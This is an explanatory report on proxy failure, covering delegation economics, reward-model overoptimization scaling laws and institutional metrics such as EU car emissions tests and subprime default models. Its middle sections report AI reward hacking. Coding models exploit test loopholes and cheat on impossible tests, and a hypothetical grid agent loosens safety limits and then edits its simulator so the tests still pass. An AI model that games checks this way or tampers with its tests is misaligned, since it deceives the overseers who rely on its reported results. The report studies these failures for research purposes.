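Carlier and Davidson concluded that the research on delegation provides little evidence for or against the scenario. One reason is that economists rarely study principals who are less intelligent than their agents. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The theorist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are possible but that the questions economists ask seldom need them. Economists who limit anyone's reasoning usually limit the agent's, or both sides' equally. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) is a recent example in which the principal knows how the world works, while the agent acts on a different and possibly mistaken picture of it.

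Hanson told Christiano that some models do have limited principals and perfectly rational agents, and that the agents in them don't earn huge extra rents. That is a fair reply, but two papers are little evidence for a claim about agents that might be far more intelligent than anyone who employs them.

Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can greatly change the best contract and the size of the rent. They cite a standard textbook's remark that there are very few general results about the form of the best contract. A modest rent in a model of sales commissions is therefore weak evidence about software that runs a company. On this view, nobody can say how large AI agency rents are without specifying the task, the competition and how much the principal can see.

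Their third reason is that a rent measures what an agent gains from its job, not what the agent does with the gains. When an employee shirks, the wages for the idle hours are part of the rent. If the employee then spends those wages on a gun and shoots the employer, the rent is no larger, though the employer is much worse off.

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether the scenario required enormous rents, he said no. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans, who had been the only superpower, would then have a competitor. People might be better off in absolute terms unless there was a conflict. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans richer as long as the two countries don't fight. But humanity would lose some of its share of influence over the future.

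This reply answers Hanson's main objection, but it also makes the scenario a less direct case of proxy collapse. If each AI system keeps doing useful work and collects only a normal rent, its proxy might never fail as dramatically as an emissions test did. The harm comes from many small gaps that add up. Hanson objected that the original essay was plainly about agency failures, since it described people getting what they measure instead of what they want. He added that worries about relative wealth are much older. Carlier and Davidson thought his reading was reasonable, because Christiano had written that the proxies would diverge from what people want.

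### The vinegar diet

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* makes a less theoretical case for doubt. Its main example is George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimization problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet, collecting careful data and telling his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled on a common-sense diet. The post argues that people usually try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there.

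The post's author also argued that the trouble should have appeared gradually, and saw no particular evidence of it at the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already widely used. Another objection was that there is no clear reason to single out the gap between easy and hard measurements. AI progress might equally favor tasks with huge datasets over tasks with little data, and one could tell stories about the harm from that too.

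Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made an argument to Carlier and Davidson that fits well with the first objection. Since the industrial revolution, people have used more and more proxies and optimized them harder, and life has generally got better. This record is better evidence than a list of failures because it includes the proxies that worked. But it doesn't rule out a proxy that fails only above a level of capability nobody has reached.

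One reply to the post pointed out that the vinegar story assumes Dantzig read the menu before anyone cooked it. The program only made recommendations, so a ridiculous one did no damage. An AI agent that acts by itself can cause harm before anyone reads its plan, and its mistakes may be much subtler than 500 gallons of vinegar. A second reply argued that the scenario applies only when AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, and that this has no historical precedent.

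### Who has to make the case

Hanson claimed that the burden of argument lies with those who say AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He never claimed that the literature proves Christiano wrong, and he corrected Carlier and Davidson when they said he saw it as strong evidence. He added that thousands of critics have complained that economic models make doubtful assumptions and that the conclusions are sensitive to them, but that one could say the same about theory in any field.

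Anyone who claims that delegation to smarter agents generally goes badly does seem to bear the burden of proof. But Carlier and Davidson claim only that the models leave out the situation that worries people, so the absence of disasters in the models is not evidence about that situation. To reject that claim, Hanson would have to show that the models do cover the situation.

Hanson argues that people constantly hire agents who can do things their employers haven't thought of. If models without such surprises failed to explain a large part of real delegation, economists would have had strong reason to write better ones. He concludes that either the surprises from AI will differ in type or scale, or someone should be able to publish a useful model of them. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had consulted expected to learn little from such models, because the conclusions follow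 almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson answered that the same is true of models of supply and demand.

Researchers have since built some of these models. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study an agent who hides some of its possible actions from an unsuspecting principal. Suppose the agent can do a job worth $90 for $12 of effort. If the principal can't verify costs, the agent can make the job appear to cost $90. The principal then pays $90 and gains nothing, while the agent keeps the whole $78 surplus. If the principal can audit costs, the agent can still secure at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus. These losses are much worse than a modest rent, but the principal is never worse off than without the agent, because the agent still has to deliver the results it promised. The hidden actions are cheaper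 ways to do the job, and none does damage.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, get a worse result. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes, and an agent that knows exactly how its actions lead to outcomes maximizes it. Random or simple behavior is safe here, and the danger comes from competence. They prove that a designer can avoid catastrophe only if the proxy carries at least

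(1 / *p*) × *D*

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value people could expect from an agent with an arbitrary goal.

Whether this number is frightening depends on the inputs. True value runs from −1 to 1. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, which fit in 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. They also assume that the designer never updates the proxy, and their main theorem assumes that knowing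 the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The model properly answers Hanson's request, since in it capability does turn a harmless agent into a catastrophic one, but it doesn't show that real AI systems meet these conditions.

### Actions the principal never thought of

The agent who earned a $20 bonus could work hard or slack off, and perfect rationality meant choosing the better option. An economist who lists the options this way has already fixed the agent's capability. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would have no other options to find.

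Suppose a more capable agent discovers a third option. For $1 of effort, it can produce work that always looks like a success but later costs the principal $500. This earns the agent $19, compared with $6 for honest work, so a rational agent will choose it. The principal pays the bonus and is $520 worse off. The agent's rent is still only $19, so the damage can't be inferred from the rent.

Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, described a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes that capturing the gas is the only way. If a chemical reaction could also reduce it but would indirectly kill everyone, the principal may have given the agent an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thought this followed so directly that economists had seen little reason to study it, and he warned against reading economists' work as proof that it can't happen.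 Marklund and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI agent manages the software for a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Economic research can help a principal who knows that the list is incomplete. In 2015 work that *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) calls pioneering, Carroll assumed that the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions, and he judged each contract by its worst case. The $20 bonus does well by this standard if only real successes earn it. An agent who can make $6 by working hard will switch to an unknown action only if it pays at least $6, which means it must succeed at least 30% of the time. The principal therefore keeps at least $24 on average,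 whichever action the agent chooses.

That guarantee requires the bonus to depend on everything the principal cares about, but a proxy always leaves something out. The guarantee fails if a fake success earns the same $20 as a real one, or if a real success has side effects that the contract ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, if nothing limits how wastefully an AI system pursues an incomplete proxy, the best result a person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the system off immediately.

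Hanson expects AI systems to surprise their principals in roughly the way human agents always have, with tolerable losses. Carlier and Davidson think most models of delegation leave out such surprises, because economists gave the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions at the start. They still disagree about whether the behavior of perfectly rational agents within a known set of actions helps predict how agents will behave when they find actions the principal never thought of.

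## The view that divergence is gradual and measurable

People who expect proxy and target to separate gradually can cite measurements, whereas both sides of the argument over delegation reason mostly from models of hypothetical agents. In experiments since 2022, researchers have optimized a weak reward model while tracking a more trusted score, which usually rises, levels off and then falls along a smooth curve. If training in general works like this, developers can see the gap between proxy and target widen and stop training before it does much harm.

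### A gold reward in place of people

Drawing such a curve requires measuring the target at every point, and paying people to judge that many answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough measure of its size) as the target, and called it the *gold reward*. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and measured the gold reward of the results.

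They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. The language model itself never changes. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, does change it. KL distance measures the amount of optimization in both cases, and for best-of-*n* sampling it depends only on *n*:

KL distance = log *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

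With natural logarithms, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a KL distance of about 1.4, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9.

If *d* is the square root of the KL distance, two short formulas describe the gold reward:

best-of-*n* sampling: gold reward = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The original model's average gold reward is defined as zero. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise.

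Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the data to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start, where it gives an infinite slope. The researchers never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept climbing after the gold reward had started to fall.

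### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at

*d* = *a* / (2*b*)

and the gold reward is back to zero at *a*/*b*, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, so the peak is at

*d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1)

and the return to zero comes at *e*^(*a*/*b*), about 2.7 times as far out. The table uses invented constants. They differ between the two methods, so only the shapes are worth comparing.

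| *d* | KL distance | Gold reward, best-of-*n* (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.25) | Gold reward, reinforcement learning (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | −1.25 | 0.98 |

The gain in the best-of-*n* column peaks at *d* = 2, or keeping the best of about 147 answers. It falls back to zero at *d* = 4, or keeping the best of about 24 million. In the reinforcement learning column, the gain peaks at *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4.

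On the best-of-*n* curve, the slope falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at *d* = 1 and zero at the peak, *d* = 2. The decline after the peak continues this trend, so nothing new happens there, just as nothing new happened at the turning point in Neth's two-feature example. In principle, the falling slope gives warning from the first step.

A developer could use it to predict where the gold reward will peak. Dividing the best-of-*n* gold reward by *d* gives *a* − *b* × *d*, which is a straight line. If the developer measures a gold reward of 0.4375 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.75 at *d* = 1, the two ratios are 0.875 and 0.75, and a line through them reaches zero at *d* = 4. The gold reward must peak at half that distance, *d* = 2, even though the developer has taken no measurements beyond *d* = 1.

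Small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot, though. If the second measurement is 0.80 instead of 0.75, the same method puts the peak at about 3.2. A developer who trusted that forecast would get a gold reward of about 0.66 instead of 1, and would have done better to stop at *d* = 1.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood optimization better. *b* fell smoothly as model size grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every size. In the invented best-of-*n* example, halving *b* would move the peak from *d* = 2 to *d* = 4 and double its height.

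That result comes from reward models that differ only in size. Size is a poorer guide across models from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one is good and the other exploits reward models' weaknesses. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%, and the largest model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

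More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in the 2022 experiments were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL distance the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

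√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

The argument models optimization as picking a winner from *N* random answers. If the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, the highest gold reward among the *N* grows only like the square root of log *N*. The KL distance, *K*, similarly limits how selective the choice can be. A developer with *M* comparisons has data on at most 2*M* answers. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimization mostly exploits errors in the reward model, because the data hold no more information about which answers are good.

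So a developer should stop optimizing at a KL distance that grows with the logarithm of the data. More data raises the peak gold reward very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range of the experiments, raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and their formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward across different set-ups. A formula with log *M* in place of its square root did almost as well in several of them. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model and left training it for later work.

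Methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, follow similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. A different simple curve fitted about equally well, so the smooth rise and fall has better support than the exact formula.

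### Stopping in time

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, as a proxy is optimized harder, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. When those assumptions hold, early stopping is easy to justify, because a developer who has seen the true reward rise and then begin to fall knows that no higher peak will follow.

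The usual KL penalty is one way to stop early. In the 2022 experiments, it made training settle sooner, but the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model was the same whatever the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Training also doesn't always follow a single rise and fall. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that stopped exploiting their reward and began solving problems properly, though some later relapsed. Proper solutions were scarce in the runs that relapsed. When the experimenters made the tasks easier, Phi-4-mini, a small model, kept solving them properly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still relapsed. A developer who checked only between the two periods of exploitation would have thought the problem had gone away.

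The larger difficulty is supplying the gold reward. In these experiments it comes from a model that can score millions of answers cheaply and is right by definition. A real developer has to rely on human judgment, which is expensive and can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want, which their experiments can't show. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. If the people giving the gold labels are fooled too, the gold reward curve keeps rising even though the hand isn't grasping the ball.

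Testing the reward model in advance is not enough either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied AI judges that choose the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the experimenters used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better models in seven of eight matched comparisons.

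The fixed test could be misleading. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83%. The writer that learned from this judge reached a gold rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by the end. Over the same period, the writer that learned from the untrained judge reached 542. The judge that did much better on the fixed test therefore left its writer worse off, though it would have been the better choice if training had stopped at the peak.

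The gold model here was itself a proxy. Raychev and colleagues trained it on Reddit votes, and it matched those votes 79% of the time on human-written stories. Nobody knows how well it matches readers' views of stories that a model has optimized. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Developers can also use fresh gold labels to repair the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies if a developer covers the same distance in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each. If *a* and *b* stay the same every time, the gold reward rises by

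*b* × *d* × log *k*

On these assumptions, every round could improve the result as much as the first. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a larger gold model. The reward models became harder to exploit, especially when each new one trained on the labels from all earlier rounds. But for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup they tried.

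### More optimization is not more capability

All these curves show what happens when someone optimizes a given model harder. The analogy with institutions is mainly about what happens when a new model can find ways to raise the proxy that the old one couldn't, and one model's curve can't show what the next model's will look like.

In the earlier invented best-of-*n* example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, a developer learns to stop at *d* = 2 and gains 1. If a more capable model is better at finding the reward model's mistakes, so that *b* is 0.5, its gold reward peaks at *d* = 1 and the gain at the old stopping point is zero. If *b* is instead 0.125, the old stopping point is merely too cautious. The developer can't tell from the old curve which of these will happen, but could tell from a few new gold measurements.

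Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of language model, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, although they had expected the larger model to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger model started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. This is evidence that a stopping point can carry over to a larger model, but it comes from only two models, both weak by today's standards.

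There is also reason to doubt that the pattern extends much further. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal mechanism. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial mechanism, but warned that later systems might actively manipulate their proxies and that the formulas might then break down.

Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem about very capable agents appears in the discussion of delegation, also prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy carries about what the designer wants, some proxy and some level of restraint will usually make the agent better than an uninformed one. The proof limits how far the agent may move from an uninformed starting policy, which is much closer to a KL penalty than to a limit on the agent's capabilities, as they describe it. The theorem supports restraint in how hard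 developers optimize, but it doesn't establish the right level of restraint or whether that level stays the same as the agent gets better at finding new strategies.

### Sudden drops in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied capability directly. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic control, a government's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. They then trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored the agents by the true reward. Network size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

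| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
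| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The third traffic proxy shows a sudden shift. The agent controls some of the cars trying to join a highway, and its reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop their own cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp were stuck, so the average commute got much longer.

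The smaller agents showed no sign of parking on the ramp. If a developer had seen only the smaller networks' results, both rewards would have suggested that the proxy was fine. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep AI systems safe.

They also tested other kinds of capability, in one traffic experiment by letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, so anyone watching only the proxy would have missed the decline. They also count longer training as a form of capability, though in this report's terms it is closer to more optimization. In Riverraid, longer training on one flawed reward helped at first and then did harm, even though neither Riverraid proxy is among the five failures in the table.

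Most of the proxies, including some that failed, had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. Only one of the traffic settings had a negative correlation. This supports the suspicion that a proxy's good agreement with the true reward on ordinary cases does little to predict what a more capable agent will do.

But the experiments don't show that sudden failure is normal. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. In Riverraid, agents that learned to avoid shooting also survived longer and collected more points, so greater skill mostly helped both rewards. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced health risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, with no sudden shift. That is a failure only if the patient cares more about cost than health.

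The drops in true reward are also sudden only from one network size to the next. A developer who measured the true reward for every new agent would catch the problem in the first agent past the threshold, but couldn't have predicted it from the earlier agents. The divergence was therefore measurable but not gradual. How much the lack of warning matters depends on how much damage one bad agent can do before someone checks it.

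Pan and colleagues tried to avoid needing the true reward by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent and flagging large differences. The best detector did well on some tasks, but every detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

### Newer experiments on capability

Language models now allow a more direct test. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on tests with three known loopholes. One of them let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They used a complete set of tests as the gold reward. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then collapsed to 12%.

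A warning sign preceded the collapse. At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about programs that used the loopholes. They asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass without solving the task. The share of programs for which the model answered all three questions clearly rose well before the model's own cheating did, and crossed their warning level about 40 training steps before cheating became frequent. When the model cheated less than 5% of the time but scored high on these questions, it was cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later.

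This supports the view that developers can anticipate problems, although the useful measurement was of the model's understanding rather than its behavior. The warning threshold was also chosen to fit these runs, and the experimenters knew the loopholes in advance.

In a further experiment, Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the complete tests. Its cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but its answers to the three questions hardly changed. When they switched it back to the flawed tests, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had cheated less under the complete tests because they didn't reward cheating, but it had kept the ability.

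Cheating also increased with model size. After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated 8% of the time, one with 7 billion 48%, and one with 14 billion 65%. Beigi and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern. Three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steep slope, but testing only the smallest model would have badly underestimated cheating in the other two.

Comparisons between finished models give mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) edited the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest they tried, cheated on 54% of tasks in one version. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older and weaker one.

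Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. On an easier set of tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the harder set, the option to stop and ask for human help cut it from 54% to 9%. The model's ability to cheat was the same in every case, so these rates reflect a model's inclination to cheat as much as its ability.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, warns against attributing the differences in such comparisons to model size, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that exploited its tests 0.6% of the time and a variant with more reinforcement learning that did so 13.9% of the time.

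Other recent results suggest that greater capability reduces reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that work with images as well as text exploited their reward less often as they grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters. With the better of two reward designs, the exploitation rate at the largest size was still 11.9%. With the poorer design, the reward favored the wrong results at every size.

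In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, while a hidden set checked whether the features covered by the first set worked together. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did much better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller.

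Part of that gap probably comes from lack of ability, since a weak model that can't make the parts of a database work together will fail the hidden tests even if it never tries to game the visible ones. Other cases were plainly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. The measure combines failures of ability with exploits, so some of the advantage of stronger models may be better programming. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in some settings it made the worst cases worse.

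The gap tended to be larger on longer tasks. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those that need more than 25,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap in the worst tenth of runs grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

This may explain some of the disagreement. A stronger model can earn its reward honestly on tasks that a weaker one can pass only by cheating, which fits the finding in *From Rebound to Remedy* that exploitation returns when honest success is scarce. If developers keep giving models the same tasks, growing capability could make the proxy more reliable. But people give stronger models longer and harder jobs, where honest success is scarce again and a visible test covers less of what they want. A downward trend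 in exploitation on a fixed set of tasks would not reflect this change.

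## Institutional metrics that held and then failed

Unlike experimenters, who can compare a proxy with a gold reward at any time, institutions often use a metric for years without checking it against its target, so researchers have to work out afterwards when the two diverged. Researchers have done this in some detail for four metrics: Europe's laboratory tests of carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from cars, statistical models of mortgage defaults in the United States, measures of the British money supply, and the h-index, a citation score for scientists. These cases can test the first two steps of the analogy, which are that some proxies tracked their targets for years before failing, and that they failed when people became able or willing to exploit them.

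### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

A new car's official CO2 figure came from a test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Regulators had last amended the test in the 1990s. For about ten years European carmakers regulated their own emissions and made little progress. In spring 2009, the European Commission set mandatory limits, with penalties for carmakers that exceeded them. Average official emissions fell by about 1% a year until 2007 and by about 3% a year from 2008. Carmakers met the 2015 target two years early.

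Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with emissions on the road, which they worked out from fuel consumption. They combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, including drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine test drives. They define the gap as

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

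The gap grew from about 8% for new cars in 2001 to 39% in 2017. Adding it to the official figures gives a rough estimate of the on-road figures.

| | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official emissions (grams per km) | 170 | 119 | −30% |
| Gap | 8% | 39% | |
| Estimated road emissions (grams per km) | 184 | 165 | −10% |

Official emissions fell by 51 grams, but emissions on the road fell by only about 18, so about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road. The test still had some value, since cars did get cleaner.

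The shrinking official figure, which automatically widens the percentage gap, explains very little of the change. In 2001, road emissions exceeded official ones by about 14 grams. By 2017, the difference had grown to about 46 grams. If it had stayed at 14, the gap in 2017 would have been only about 11%.

The test had no clearly stable period. In German drivers' fuel logs, the gap between official and actual fuel consumption was 7% in 2001, 21% in 2010 and 37% in 2017, with faster growth after 2007. A Swiss motoring association has tested about 20 popular models a year since 1996, and the gap in its results grew by about 35 percentage points over two decades. The test was therefore fairly accurate around 2001 but already becoming less so, and the mandatory limits came after the faster growth had begun. Carmakers may have been preparing for limits they saw coming. Some car taxes also depended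 on the official figures, which gave carmakers another reason to want low ones.

The studies that Tietge and colleagues review attribute most of the gap's growth to carmakers tuning cars for the test and using loopholes in its rules. For example, the laboratory test relies on figures for how strongly air and tires resist a car's motion. Carmakers supplied these figures themselves, and independent testers got higher ones. One study attributes more than a third of the gap to this difference, and another attributes more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. The gap also jumped when carmakers redesigned a model, as one would expect if they tuned each new design to the test. Some of the growth had other causes. For instance, air conditioning became almost universal, but the laboratory always tested cars with it switched off.

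After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Carmakers were under less pressure because they had met that year's target and had until 2020 to meet the next one. They may also have used up most of the available tricks. Under either explanation, official emissions would stop falling too, as they did in 2017 for the first time on record, so we can't distinguish between them from these data. Tietge and colleagues also mention closer public scrutiny, fewer new models before a change of test, and falling sales of diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps.

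The gap depends on how people drive. When the Spanish website km77 lowered the top speed in its road tests, the gap for the same cars fell by about 18 percentage points. The upward trend is more reliable than any single estimate because it appears in all 15 sources.

Drivers and motoring clubs had evidence of the gap first. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group behind the 2019 study, only began investigating it in 2012, using data on about 28,000 cars from a German website where drivers had been logging their fuel use since 2001. In 2019, its researchers were still asking for official measurements of emissions on the road.

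### Credit scores and subprime mortgages

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit. Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to predict how many of these borrowers would default, but the models badly underestimated the number before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that one cause was a change in how lenders chose borrowers.

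The models relied on *hard information*, which a lender can document and pass on, such as a borrower's credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan divided by the value of the house). *Soft information* is anything relevant to default that a lender can learn but can't easily prove to others. For example, a loan officer might discover that an applicant is likely to lose their job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

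Collecting soft information costs money, but a lender that keeps its loans has good reason to collect it. After 2000, lenders sold a rapidly growing share of subprime loans to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors could not verify soft information, so they did not pay extra for it.

Suppose an interview costs $300 and saves a lender $1,000 on average in avoided losses if it keeps the loan. If the lender sells a share *s* of its loans, at a price that doesn't depend on the interview, interviewing is worthwhile only if

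(1 − *s*) × 1,000 ≥ 300

The lender will stop interviewing once it sells more than 70% of its loans. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, but 80 have a 5% chance of defaulting and the other 20 have a 50% chance. If interviews identify the risky 20 and the lender turns them down, 5% of its borrowers default. If it stops interviewing and lends to everyone, 14% default. A model fitted to the earlier loans will still predict 5%, because the credit scores are the same.

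Rajan and colleagues first looked for signs that lenders had stopped using soft information. If lenders use it, borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio will often pay different interest rates. These two numbers explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and almost 50% in 2006. Interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike. This happened about three times as fast among borrowers with low scores, for whom soft information matters most.

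Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to about 270,000 loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict whether later loans would default within two years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors the paper reports.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (percentage points) | Error as a share of actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
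| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 77% |

Between 2001 and 2003 the default rate fell, but by less than the borrowers' hard information implied, so the model's error grew. Anyone who watched only defaults would have seen the improvement and missed the growing error.

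To check whether the model had been bad at predicting new loans from the start, Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test on loans whose borrowers had supplied little documentation. They fitted a model to loans made in 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on loans made in 1999, then did the same for 2000 with one more year of data. In both years the error was less than one percentage point and not statistically different from zero. For loans with full documentation, the error was about zero in 1999 but a significant 1.8 points in 2000. These results suggest that the model worked reasonably well at first, but the record of success covers only about four years.

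Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. Rajan and colleagues tested it by adding to the model the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time. They also refitted the model every year on all earlier loans.

| Year of loan | Original error | After refitting | After refitting and adding house prices |
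|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

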